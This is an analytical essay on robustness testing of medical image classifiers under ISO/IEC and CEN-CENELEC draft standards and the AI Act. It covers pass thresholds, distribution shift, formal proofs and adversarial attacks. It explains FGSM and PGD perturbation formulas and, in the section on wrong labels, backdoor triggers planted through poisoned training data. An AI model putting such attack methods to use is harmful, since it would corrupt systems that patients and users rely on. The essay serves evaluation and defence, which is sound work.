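### The data for each test

Test data make up a large part of the procedure, and ISO distinguishes three types:

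- A common dataset represents one domain, such as ordinary X-rays from the intended hospitals. Testers often apply automatic changes to it.
- Instance-level contrastive data consist of pairs, one normal and one abnormal, which should differ only in the property under test.
- Set-level contrastive data consist of two separate sets, which can differ in size and source. The main difference between them must be the property under test.

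Comparing a clearer and a grainier version of the same X-ray suits natural perturbations, because the tester can see how the grain affected each image. Real pairs may be hard to get because a second X-ray at another dose exposes the patient to more radiation, so a company would often have to simulate the grain. An adversarial attack also yields a pair, the original image and the altered copy.

Testing for distribution shift usually requires two separate datasets, and the requirement about the "main difference" is hard to meet here. A new hospital may have a different scanner, older patients and more pneumonia cases. The company must match the two datasets on age and disease to find out whether the classifier can handle the new scanner, but it doesn't need to match them if it only wants to know whether the classifier works at that hospital.

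The draft also describes cross-validation, in which developers retrain a network on different parts of a dataset and test it on the rest. Stable results suggest that the network does not depend too heavily on particular training images. ISO accepts that this gives only a rough estimate of how well performance will hold up. If all the parts come from the same hospitals, cross-validation does not measure how the network will perform at a new hospital.

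### The provider sets the pass mark

For each approach that produces a verdict, ISO requires the organisation to set the threshold before the assessment and justify it in its documentation. The choice must take account of the task, domain, particular use, context, existing knowledge and good practice. For a high-risk system under the AI Act, that organisation would normally be the provider, which has an interest in the system passing.

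The draft provides some protection against convenient choices. If testers divide the domain into parts, they must judge each part against its own threshold, so good results on normal-dose images cannot make up for bad ones at low doses. New risks found during development require new thresholds. Once the system is in use, the organisation must test it on representative data against the same thresholds, at intervals that depend on the risk.

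However, an organisation that sets no threshold when it plans the system must set one during development, in the light of a baseline performance evaluation, when it may already know roughly how well the model performs. A company that has seen a drop of 4 points in an early trial can choose a limit of 5 and still have set it before the formal assessment. Readers of the test report therefore need to know when and why the threshold was set, as well as the result.

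### Two sentences on measuring attacks

The subclause on measuring adversarial robustness is two sentences long. Testers can calculate the misclassification rate under "a fixed maximum input perturbation" and create the perturbations with methods such as the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD). ISO also lists mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, among these methods, which is odd because such research does not normally produce altered inputs.

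FGSM works out, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker increases the classifier's loss L. It then changes every pixel by the maximum amount ε in the harmful direction:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of L(f(x), y) with respect to x)

PGD repeats the idea in many smaller steps. After each step, it pulls the image back within the limit if the total change exceeds it. PGD usually finds more damaging changes than FGSM, so a classifier might get 60% of images right under FGSM and only 35% under PGD at the same ε (both figures are invented). The company could report either figure as the classifier's robustness at that ε, though a stronger attack might lower accuracy further.

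The paragraph doesn't specify ε, a minimum attack strength or how much the attacker knows. It also doesn't specify how to count images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The draft does provide a decision rule for attacks indirectly, because it includes adversarial testing as an example of a performance drop. But a threshold for that drop means little until somebody has fixed ε and the attack.

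### What a formal proof certifies

A proof of robustness doesn't depend on which attacks the tester chooses. ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), states that statistics can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance, but proving it takes some form of formal analysis. One example in the standard is whether changing a single pixel can alter a network's answer. For a black-and-white X-ray with a million pixels and 256 shades, there are 255 million such changes, which a tester could try given enough time, but there are more than 30 quadrillion ways to change two pixels.

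For small pixel changes, the property to prove is:

f(x + δ) = f(x), for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A successful proof shows that no change within this region alters the answer for image x. It also covers attacks not yet invented, if they stay inside the region. Like the earlier proof about rotations, it applies only to that image and does not show that the answer was right.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), the draft of the same standard, lets analysts assess stability in two ways. They can check whether the output's variation stays under a threshold set in advance, or they can look for the largest region in which the network is stable, though somebody still has to judge that result. Neither method specifies how large a region is enough, or for what share of its test images a company needs a proof.

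Proofs and attacks can work together. Suppose that an attack leaves 35% of the classifier's answers right, and that analysts can prove 20% of the test images both correct and stable for the same ε. The true worst-case score must lie between the two:

20% ≤ worst-case score ≤ 35%

For the 15% in between, the attack found no damaging change, but the analysts could not prove that none exists. Results like this are common with large networks because the calculations become very slow or rely on approximations too cautious to settle the question. ISO/IEC acknowledges that formal methods can have trouble with scale.

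Formal proof suits small perturbations because a formula can describe the whole region of perturbed inputs. These include some natural perturbations, such as a rotation of up to 5 degrees or a limited change in brightness. Image grain is harder because random noise occasionally produces a very large change, and a region wide enough to contain nearly all the noise may be too wide for a proof.

Distribution shift is harder still, because no simple formula describes "all the X-rays that the new hospital will take". In a proposal for Part 2, BSI, the British standards body, gives one reason why nobody can test every input: a network's domain of use may be open and difficult to confine. This is also an obstacle for proofs, because a proof requires a bounded domain. When conditions change, the evaluator has to ask, as ISO/IEC puts it in the 2021 overview, whether the new conditions still belong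 to the domain where the properties are provable. Images from a new scanner are likely to fall outside it.

### Tests and acceptance in the cybersecurity draft

The European cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, goes further on attacks than ISO's two sentences, at least in its structure. In the scope clause, CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal against a particular vulnerability. The testing clause has separate headings for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks, the exploitation of models or algorithms, combined tests, and red-team exercises, in which testers act as attackers.

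Adversarial testing has four subclauses: general requirements, identifying relevant attacks, designing and running tests, and assumptions about what the attacker knows. These assumptions can greatly change a test's result, because an attacker with a copy of the X-ray classifier can calculate gradients and run PGD directly, while one who sees only its diagnoses has to work by trial and error. If the finished standard requires companies to state and justify their assumptions, their test results will be much easier to compare.

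A short subclause headed "Acceptance criteria" follows. According to the contents list, it begins on the same page as two other subclauses on testing and the clause on documentation, which leaves hardly any room for numerical limits for different attacks and uses. An earlier subclause links the acceptance of risks to the risk controls for the whole AI system, and the stated aim in the introduction is "proportionate, evidence-based mitigation". Most likely, companies will have to derive their own limits from their risk assessment, much as under ISO's draft.

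Public comment on CEN-CENELEC's draft closed in Germany on 15 July 2026, and the committee may still change these clauses.

### One classifier, two verdicts

The figures in this example are invented. A company's X-ray classifier correctly classifies 94% of normal images, 90% of images with added noise, 81% of images from a new hospital and 35% of images under attack. The table applies the performance-drop rule with two sets of thresholds, in percentage points.

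| Test | Score | Drop | Lenient threshold | Verdict | Strict threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 90% | 4 | 5 | Robust | 3 | Not robust |
| New hospital | 81% | 13 | 15 | Robust | 10 | Not robust |
| Attack | 35% | 59 | 60 | Robust | 20 | Not robust |

The same classifier passes every test with the lenient thresholds and fails every test with the strict ones. ISO's rule would allow either set of thresholds if the company had fixed it in advance and could justify it. A limit of 60 points under attack would be very hard to justify for the classifier alone, since it would then get most images wrong. The company might argue that the hospital's archive rejects altered files before they reach the classifier, but then it ought to test the archive too.

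The choice of measure can also change whether a classifier passes. Suppose that, of every 100 answers, the noise turned 7 from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right. The score would fall from 94% to 90%, but at least 10% of the answers would have changed. If the limits were a 5-point drop in score and 5% of answers changed, the classifier would pass on performance drop but fail a targeted test that required its answers to stay the same.

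The error rate under attack also depends on which mistakes are counted. If a classifier misreads 65 of 100 images under attack, its error rate is 65%. But if it had already misread 6 of those 65 and read the other 94 images correctly, the attack caused mistakes on 59 of 94, or 63%. A company with a limit of 64% would fail if it counted all the mistakes and pass if it counted only the new ones.

The number of images also matters. If the company tested 200 images from its usual hospitals and 200 from the new one, the 95% margin of error on the 13-point drop would be about 6 points. The true drop could be from about 7 to 19 points, so the test could not show that it was below 15. With 5,000 images in each group, the margin would shrink to a little over 1 point, and the pass would be convincing. ISO's rule for the performance drop compares only the measured figure with the threshold. The 2021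 ISO/IEC overview is more rigorous because it includes an appropriate statistical test among the things an evaluator needs for a decision.

### Do the texts leave too much to the provider?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that a standard written for every sector can be so general that companies comply only superficially, choosing whatever tests and limits are convenient. In its request for standards, the Commission asks for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on applying them. Tamponi and colleagues also refer to a checklist for assessing draft harmonised standards, under which the mandatory parts should leave no room for arbitrary choices.

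They wrote in November 2025, shortly before the date of ISO's draft, that its level of detail remained to be seen. The draft answers part of their criticism by giving companies a choice of measures, setting rules about data and requiring companies to justify what they do. But their criticism still applies to thresholds, attacks and AI systems other than neural networks.

Their main illustration is a comparison of two published systems for medical images. Both use the same broad type of neural network to detect disease, and both studies report AUROC, on which 1 is a perfect score. The tests are otherwise very different:

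| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Scanned slides of stained tissue | Chest X-rays |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | A hospital in Shenzhen, China |
| Test data | University of Aachen, Germany | The same hospital, and a US collection |
| Threat tested | Six attacks, each at three strengths | A change of population |
| Results reported | AUROC before and after, and the attacks' success rate | AUROC before and after |

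Tamponi and colleagues take this as evidence that what counts as robust can change greatly between similar systems. The comparison shows how freely researchers can choose what counts as robust, but it is weaker evidence that the two products need different tests. The kidney system also moved from one collection of images to another, so its developers could have reported a population shift, and somebody could also tamper with a tuberculosis X-ray. A buyer of either system would want to know about both dangers, especially since a good score on one may not predict a good score on the other.

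The tuberculosis test also shows how hard it is to isolate a shift. The Chinese images came with confirmed diagnoses of tuberculosis, whereas the American ones showed features associated with the disease and included other lung abnormalities. Any fall in AUROC could therefore come partly from the labels' different meanings. Under ISO's rule for separate datasets, a company would have to correct for this or define the shift to include both changes.

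#### The case for thresholds that depend on context

A single pass mark for all high-risk systems would be a mistake, because the same drop can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays a year and will accept at most 100 additional wrong results. If u is the share of the classifier's mistakes that nobody catches, the largest acceptable drop is:

t = 100 / (10,000 × u)

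If the program works alone, u = 1 and t is 1 percentage point. If a radiologist checks every image and catches 95% of the mistakes, u = 0.05 and t is 20 points. The classifier in the example, with its 13-point drop at the new hospital, would fail in one setting and pass in the other, for good reasons. (These figures are also invented, and a radiologist who has come to trust the program may catch far fewer mistakes.)

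ISO/IEC describes evaluating robustness as case-specific because organisations need different goals and metrics. Even the choice of score depends on the use. In an example from Tamponi and colleagues, a filter that selects videos for children should rarely let a harmful one through, even if it blocks many harmless ones, while a shop may accept false alarms to catch more thieves.

The critics accept that tolerances should be tighter where the risks are higher, so they do not want one universal number. They propose general standards, with more specific ones for each field under them. Each field would have a list of the relevant perturbations, and an online repository would collect recommended tests that experts could update faster than a standard. The disagreement is over whether each company in a field such as chest imaging should choose its own limits or the field as a whole should set them.

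The case for common choices is strongest where context explains least. A hospital's staffing is a good reason for a different limit on the performance drop. It is no reason to use a weak attack, to test 200 images where 5,000 are needed, or to leave out the value of ε. A standard could fix those parts of the procedure, and require companies to show how they calculated their limits, without setting the limits itself. At present, the texts supply the following:

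| Kind of robustness | Quantity | Procedure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Misclassification rate at a fixed maximum change; performance drop; the region in which a proof shows that the answer stays the same | Two attack methods named in ISO's draft, with no minimum strength; formal proof under 24029-2; a fuller testing clause in draft prEN 18282 | No figure in ISO's draft; prEN 18282 has a short subclause on acceptance criteria |
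| Natural perturbation | Performance drop, failure rate or probability of violation; a proof for some bounded changes | The most detailed: paired images, automatic changes and repeated sampling | No figure; the provider sets and justifies it in advance |
| Distribution shift | Performance drop between two populations | Two datasets whose main difference is the shift; formal proof is of little use | No figure; the provider sets and justifies it in advance |

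## Where do the categories overlap?

The texts use different criteria to classify failures. Article 15 of the AI Act classifies them by intent, while DIS 24029-3, the ISO/IEC draft on statistical testing, classifies them by whether they fall inside or outside the domain of use. Researchers' formulas distinguish them by what changes, with a perturbation changing a single input and a distribution shift changing the whole population of inputs.

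These lines cross. Suppose the maker of the X-ray classifier designed it for adult chest X-rays from a list of scanners, at normal and low doses. An example exists for every combination:

| What changes | Nobody intended it | Somebody intended it |
|---|---|---|
| One image, still inside the domain | A low dose makes one image grainy | An intruder adds a faint crafted pattern to one image |
| One image, now outside the domain | A technician uploads a knee X-ray by mistake | A fraudster submits an X-ray of a plastic model |
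| The population, with every image inside the domain | A flu winter brings far more pneumonia | A clinic paid per pneumonia case sends mostly patients whom the program tends to overdiagnose |
| The population, with images outside the domain | The hospital buys an unlisted scanner | An intruder changes the scanner's settings so that every image comes out distorted |

Article 15 separates the table's two columns, the formulas separate the top two rows from the bottom two, and the ISO/IEC draft separates data inside the domain from data outside it. Even this last distinction is less clear than the table suggests, because the draft also counts data from inside the domain as out-of-distribution (OOD) if the mix has changed. The flu winter would then fall under OOD robustness, although every image is ordinary.

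A changed input can also stay inside the domain when the change exceeds the size limit ε. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but usually a large one by the standard measures. An X-ray shifted this way is still an ordinary X-ray, but a test limited to small ε would leave it out.

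### How one formula turns into another

Suppose a detector wears out and adds grain to every image a hospital takes. Draw an image x and its diagnosis y from the training population P, then draw grain δ from the noise model N. All the pairs (x + δ, y) together make up a new population Q, so:

loss on Q = mean of L(f(x + δ), y), over (x, y) drawn from P and δ drawn from N

The right-hand side is the average loss for natural perturbations, extended from one image to all of them. The perturbation and the shift are the same event. If only a share s of the images is grainy, the shift is milder. With the invented accuracies used earlier, 94% on normal images and 90% on noisy ones:

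accuracy on Q = (1 − s) × 94% + s × 90%

This gives 93.8% if one image in twenty is grainy and 90% if all of them are.

Natural perturbations and distribution shift overlap only partly. A new hospital treats different people, so adding noise to the training images cannot produce the new hospital's images. Noise is not a shift if the training images already contained the same amount of it.

Attacks can also form a population because, as Gilmer and colleagues observe, any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces inputs with a fixed distribution. If an intruder adds the same pattern to every X-ray, the company can collect examples and retrain the classifier on them, much as it would for a new scanner. But if the intruder computes a new pattern against each version of the classifier, the company has no stable Q to train on. An attack is therefore hard to treat as an ordinary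 shift when its inputs depend on f.

#### A worst case without an attacker

A tester may want to know the worst angle at which a technician could position a patient:

worst rotation loss = maximum of L(f(x rotated by θ), y), over all θ from −5° to 5°

Searching for the most damaging change is an adversarial method, but crooked positioning and changes in lighting can also occur without an attacker. *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017) cites earlier work in which minimal changes in lighting fooled automated driving systems. Its own method searches for natural-looking changes, such as slightly different strokes in a handwritten digit, that make a classifier misread the number.

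Whether such inputs count as adversarial examples depends on the definition. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) distinguishes an adversarial perturbation from random noise by defining it as the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, which doesn't require an attacker. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow prefers a definition that requires an attacker who intends the model to make a mistake, but doesn't require a small change. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples", acknowledges that the field has no standard definition of it.

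The German standards body's specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 describes adversarial robustness as resistance to attacks that use mathematically optimised perturbations, and corruption robustness as resistance to naturally occurring noise and outliers. A rotation can occur naturally, but the worst rotation for a model is found by optimisation, so it partly fits both descriptions.

Goodfellow's definition also covers attacks that fail. If every adversarial example fooled the model by definition, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%, however good the defence. The European cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, has this problem if read literally, because CEN-CENELEC defines an adversarial example as an input that results in unwanted behaviour. ISO/IEC avoids it by requiring only that somebody designed the input to cause an incorrect response.

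#### From the average to the worst case

Random testing can also turn into a search for the worst case. Let p be the share of random changes that make the classifier misread a particular image. If a tester tries n of them, then:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each random try has a probability p = 0.001 of causing a failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 10% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. From the same 5,000 results, a tester can measure robustness to noise by reporting the average, or come close to measuring the worst case by reporting the worst result.

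A fraudster who knows nothing about machine learning could scan one film thousands of times and submit the copy that gets the desired diagnosis. The fraudster would be deliberately selecting noise that occurs naturally in scanning.

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) defines a range of tests between the average and worst case. The tester chooses a tolerated share of failures, ρ (rho). A smaller ρ makes the test stricter, and the test approaches the worst case as ρ approaches zero. For example, an image with a failure rate of p = 0.001 passes at ρ = 0.01 but fails at ρ = 0.0001.

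A model can pass tests with random noise and still be easy to attack. If only one random change in a trillion is harmful, a billion random tries have about a 0.1% chance of finding one, whereas an attacker who can compute the right direction may need only a few steps. Even so, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer et al., 2019) argues that errors under attack and under random noise have a common origin.

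### Does the ISO/IEC draft follow its own categories?

DIS 24029-3 requires an organisation to record whether it is testing in-domain or OOD robustness. The draft supports both answers for adversarial attacks. It places adversarial robustness inside in-domain robustness, but it also gives adversarial testing as an example of a performance drop. The decision rule for performance drops compares in-domain data with out-of-domain data, so if attacked X-rays count as in-domain, the comparison has no out-of-domain data.

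Even if the decision rule is read as distinguishing expected from unexpected conditions, as with noise, it is unclear what to record for attacked images. One laboratory could follow the definition and write "in-domain", while another could follow the decision rule and write "OOD". The second could add that attacked images often have a different distribution from ordinary ones, which the draft treats as a sign of OOD robustness.

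Slightly dimmer images are also hard to categorize. ISO/IEC gives small changes in pixel intensity from natural effects as an example of a natural distribution shift, but it also lists lighting changes among the perturbations that a tester can apply to images. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) uses "natural shift" to mean one that isn't produced by perturbing or transforming images. On that usage, photographs from a different place would qualify, but artificially dimmed copies of existing photographs would not. A tester who treats dimming as a perturbation would compare bright and dim copies of the same X-rays, while one who treats it as a natural shift would use a separate set of X-rays from a room that produces dimmer images.

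Accents in speech also fall into both categories. The draft lists accent variations as perturbations, next to background noise, but its main example of out-of-distribution robustness includes the Austrian pronunciation of German. A developer can resolve this by stating which accents belong to the intended domain.

#### The changed sex ratio

In the draft's example of a speech recogniser whose users are 80% men instead of 50%, the earlier invented scores of 94% for men and 86% for women give this change in the overall score:

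change in the share of men × gap between the groups = (0.8 − 0.5) × (94 − 86) = 2.4 percentage points

If the recogniser worked equally well for both groups, the ratio would make no difference. The robustness concern therefore depends on both a fairness gap and a shift, and a fairness test would find the gap even without the shift. Nolte and colleagues note that the AI Act's documentation rules already require accuracy figures for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used.

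The two tests can still give different results for the same remedy. A developer could remove the gap by making the recogniser worse for men, so that it scored 86% for everyone. The overall score would no longer depend on the ratio, so the recogniser would look perfectly robust to this shift, but no user would be better off. Conversely, a recogniser with a large gap easily passes the robustness test as long as the ratio stays near one half.

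### Hard cases

#### Photographs that nobody altered

For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues collected 7,500 ordinary photographs that fool image classifiers. They chose 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures used to train and test classifiers. For each class, they downloaded new photographs, removed those that ResNet-50, a standard type of classifier, got right, and picked clear pictures from the rest by hand. For dragonflies, the first filter cut 81,413 photographs to 8,925, and a second, which limited repeated mistakes, left 1,452, of which they kept 80.

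A different classifier, DenseNet-121, was right on only about 2% of the finished collection, ImageNet-A, while the researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%. They also measured the distance between ImageNet-A and ImageNet by comparing the features a neural network extracts from each set of images. Two of ImageNet's own test sets were about 1 apart, and ImageNet-A was about 50 away from either.

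These photographs fit all three kinds of robustness to some extent. The researchers searched for mistakes, as an attacker would, but the mistakes had natural causes, such as a misleading background. The collection as a whole is also a large distribution shift, which *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compares with synthetic shifts.

*MagNet* (2017), a paper on defending classifiers, excludes natural mistakes from its definition of adversarial examples, partly because people would have to collect and label huge numbers of pictures to find them. Hendrycks and colleagues showed that graduate students could do this in several months, and an attacker needs only one such picture, so the work involved is a poor reason for excluding natural mistakes.

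Which category an image belongs to also depends on the classifier. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) examined 962 models and found that 801 classified less than 30% of ImageNet-A correctly. But accuracy on ImageNet-A rose rapidly among models with over 80% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures. A photograph that was an adversarial example for ResNet-50 may be easy for a later model, so the photograph alone is not enough to determine its category.

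#### Altered objects

An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put carefully designed stickers on it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could more easily cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. Wind can also knock over a sign, and the car's camera would record much the same scene. A tester could use one set of photographs of fallen signs to test for both causes.

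The size limit ε doesn't help much here, because a fallen sign changes a large part of the image. The limit also poorly describes what attackers generally do. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that could be attacked only with an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. People who stream stolen boxing matches, for instance, can visibly crop the video to evade detection, because their viewers don't mind. A standard that defines adversarial examples by small changes therefore leaves out many attacks.

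#### Wrong labels in the training data

Suppose 200 of an X-ray classifier's training images show a small metal marker on the patient's skin, and all 200 are labeled "healthy" although the patients had pneumonia. The classifier may learn to report "healthy" whenever the marker appears. This is a data error if a clerk exported the wrong column of a spreadsheet, but a backdoor attack if an intruder changed the labels. A backdoor attack is a form of data poisoning in which the attacker trains a model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears. The files, the trained classifier and its later mistakes could be identical in both cases.

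Statistical analysis cannot always reveal whether a trigger was planted or occurred naturally in the data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that the two are indistinguishable without strong assumptions about the data. An attacker may not need to plant a trigger at all, because some features already work as one, such as the presence of a tennis ball in ImageNet images. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most types of planted backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

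None of the three formulas was designed for bad labels. They take the classifier f as given and change the input x or the population Q, whereas bad labels change f. Bad labels also make P unreliable as a standard of comparison. If the test images have the same wrong labels, the classifier will be marked correct for repeating them.

#### People who adapt to a score

Suppose a bank's credit-scoring model gives higher scores to applicants with savings. One applicant saves €2,000 over a year. Another borrows €2,000 from a friend and returns it the day after applying. Both deliberately changed the input to get a better score, and the model receives the same figure for each.

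Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this as a game. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier, and the other, Contestant, changes the input in response, at some cost. If many people do so, the classifier's performance may fall sharply. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) calls the result a distribution shift with an unusual property, which is that the model itself determines the shift through its effect on users. The notation needs a small addition:

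loss on Q(f) = mean of L(f(x′), y′), over people who have changed x to x′ in response to f

Here y′ is the true outcome after the change, for example whether the applicant repays the loan. When the bank replaces f, people respond differently and Q(f) changes again. The applicants resemble an attacker who adapts to each new defence, but they may all be honest and entitled to apply.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes improvement, which changes the true outcome for the better, from gaming, which changes only the prediction. The saver may have become more likely to repay, but the borrower has not. Hardt and colleagues judge the classifier against the applicant's original input, which makes sense for gaming but would count the saver's better score as a mistake.

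A classifier can even become more accurate when people adapt to it. According to *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026), a model that relies on causes of the outcome can encourage people to move away from borderline cases, if they are willing to change enough. Relying on mere correlations is more likely to reward gaming. Whether the shift threatens robustness therefore depends on what the model has learned and what its users want.

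### Should noise and shift be one category?

Researchers often avoid some of these problems by merging natural perturbations and distribution shift into one category. Tamponi and colleagues treat "natural robustness" and distribution shift as the same thing, because noise or blur makes the test data differ from the training data. The formula for the worn detector supports this view, and merging the two also fits Article 15's division by intent.

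The merged category is too broad for testing. Adding noise to existing X-rays costs far less than collecting newly diagnosed images from another hospital. If both count as evidence of "natural robustness", the company has a reason to run only the cheaper test, and a buyer may not notice that the other is missing. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* also warns that robustness to synthetic shifts doesn't necessarily carry over to natural ones.

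DIN's term "corruption robustness" is more precise because it refers to noise and outliers, so readers would not expect it to cover data from a new hospital. A test report could still use the broad heading if it also stated whether the tester altered existing images or collected new ones.

### When overlap is harmless

The best defence of overlapping categories is that they help people choose tests. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) groups data drift, adversarial attacks and component failures under "technical robustness and safety". It lists checks including stress tests, drift monitoring, red teaming and chaos engineering (deliberately disrupting parts of a system to see how it responds). An assessor can work through the list without deciding whether a fallen stop sign is a natural perturbation or a distribution shift. If two categories lead to the same test, the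 company loses a little time, but a gap between categories could leave a serious weakness untested.

ISO/IEC also accepts that nobody can list every way to specify the circumstances a system must withstand, because these depend on how the system is used. This is a convincing reason for developers planning tests not to insist on exclusive categories. AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, gives an example where using more than one category helps. A program sorts reports into true and false, and the developer tests it by replacing 5% of the words at random. This is a reasonable test for ordinary variation in wording, but people who file false reports have a motive to choose their words carefully, so the developer should also search for the most misleading replacements.

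The defence is weaker when each category has its own threshold. The lenient thresholds in the earlier example allowed a drop of 5 percentage points for noise and 15 for a new hospital. If the X-ray classifier drops 8 points because of a worn detector, it fails the noise test but passes if the company calls the same images a distribution shift. ISO/IEC gives no rule for a condition that fits two categories. The simplest solution would be to apply the stricter threshold unless the company can explain why the looser one suits the actual use.

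The defence fails when a legal duty depends on the category, as with the separate robustness and cybersecurity duties in Article 15. The search for the worst rotation is useful evidence of how the classifier handles crooked positioning, but a company that files it under "adversarial testing" may submit it only for the cybersecurity duty. The ISO/IEC draft could lead a company to make the opposite mistake, by including its tests against attackers in a report on in-domain robustness and assuming that a European robustness standard would cover them. Running both tests would not correct either mistake, because the company would still have to show which duty each result supports.

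## Does robustness of one kind bring robustness of another?

Training an image classifier to resist attacks usually also helps it handle random noise, but training it on noise gives almost no protection against a strong attack. Neither kind of training reliably prepares it for a new population of images. Most of the experiments suggest that a standard cannot safely require only one test, because success in one does not imply success in the others.

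Nearly all of these experiments use ImageNet or CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour pictures in ten classes.

### Noise and attacks

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, published in 2019, Gilmer et al. gave a geometric reason to expect a link. Picture an image as a point with one coordinate for each pixel value, and suppose that a flat surface separates the images a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. Add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and let p be the share of noisy copies that land on the wrong side. Then:

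distance to the nearest error = −σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, and for p = 1% it is about −2.33. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore about 0.23 away from the original picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 away. An attacker can therefore fool this classifier with a change less than a twentieth the size of the random noise that fools it 1% of the time.

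The boundary of a real neural network is not flat, but most of the nearest errors the researchers found for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were at roughly the predicted distance. Reducing errors in noise should therefore push adversarial examples further away, though the reduction has to be enormous. By the same formula, keeping every error at least 5 units away would require an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵, even in heavy noise with σ = 0.6, and that rate is too low to confirm by plain sampling.

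The main defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network throughout its training and teach it the right answers for the altered images. In the earlier notation, they look for the classifier f that minimises

mean of [maximum of L(f(x + δ), y), over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε], over the training pairs (x, y)

Gilmer et al. found that adversarial training also reduced errors on noisy CIFAR-10 images, and that training on noise moderately improved resistance to small attacks. The exception was MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, where an adversarially trained network resisted small attacks but classified only 78% of digits correctly under Gaussian noise, against 97% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to push each pixel towards black or white, which removes small changes but doesn't help with large ones.

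In a much larger comparison, *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 229 models on seven datasets and confirmed the link in one direction only. Adversarial training improved resistance to both noise and attacks, but training on random noise left accuracy near zero under the strongest attacks. They conclude that robustness to noise comes "for free" with adversarial training, and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve noise robustness.

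Their measure makes this look cheaper than it is. It counts only images that the network classified correctly before the noise, so a network that gets more clean images wrong isn't penalised for them. Multiplying the measure by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that the network gets right both before and after the noise. For one type of network on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Training | Clean images | Strong attack | Noise up to ±0.03 | Noise up to ±0.08 | Noise up to ±0.12 |
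|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 0.0 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 44.6 |
| Random noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 93.3 | 85.6 | 66.4 |
| Adversarial | 83.8 | 46.3 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |

In light noise, the ordinary network is more accurate than the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network is more accurate only in the heaviest noise, where another network, trained on Gaussian noise, matched it with 79.6% accuracy. A company that cares only about noisy images would do at least as well to train on noisy images, but adversarial training is worth its drawbacks when someone might attack the system.

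### Noise is only one natural perturbation

Training that helps with noise can make a classifier worse at other natural perturbations, such as fog or reduced contrast. CIFAR-10-C applies such corruptions artificially to the CIFAR-10 test set, each at five strengths. Gilmer et al. measured accuracy on the heaviest fog at 77% for an ordinary network, 44% after adversarial training and 38% after noise training.

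Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained much of this by frequency. High frequencies in an image are fine details that change from one pixel to the next, and low frequencies are broad, gradual variations. Noise disturbs a lot of fine detail, while fog and reduced contrast mostly affect the broad variations. When the researchers added patterns of a single frequency to test images, an ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Both adversarial training and noise training made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. The networks had learned to rely less on fine detail, so disturbing the broad variations reduced their accuracy more.

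They also tested AutoAugment, which trains a network on a varied mixture of image transformations. These are some of their accuracy figures on CIFAR-10-C, in percent:

| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Glass blur | Brightness | Fog | Average of 15 corruptions | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96 | 68 | 57 | 95 | 90 | 77 | 100 |
| Bell-curve noise | 94 | 92 | 80 | 92 | 72 | 83 | 98 |
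| Adversarial | 87 | 83 | 80 | 87 | 73 | 81 | 108 |
| AutoAugment | 97 | 78 | 76 | 96 | 95 | 86 | 64 |

For the last column, the researchers divided a network's errors on each corruption by the ordinary network's errors on the same corruption, then averaged the results (lower is better). Adversarial training improves average accuracy from 77% to 81% but worsens relative error from 100 to 108, because relative error gives great weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. On brightness, for example, errors rise from 5% to 13%, a ratio of more than 2.5. Whether adversarial training improves robustness to natural perturbations on this benchmark therefore depends on how the tester combines the results.

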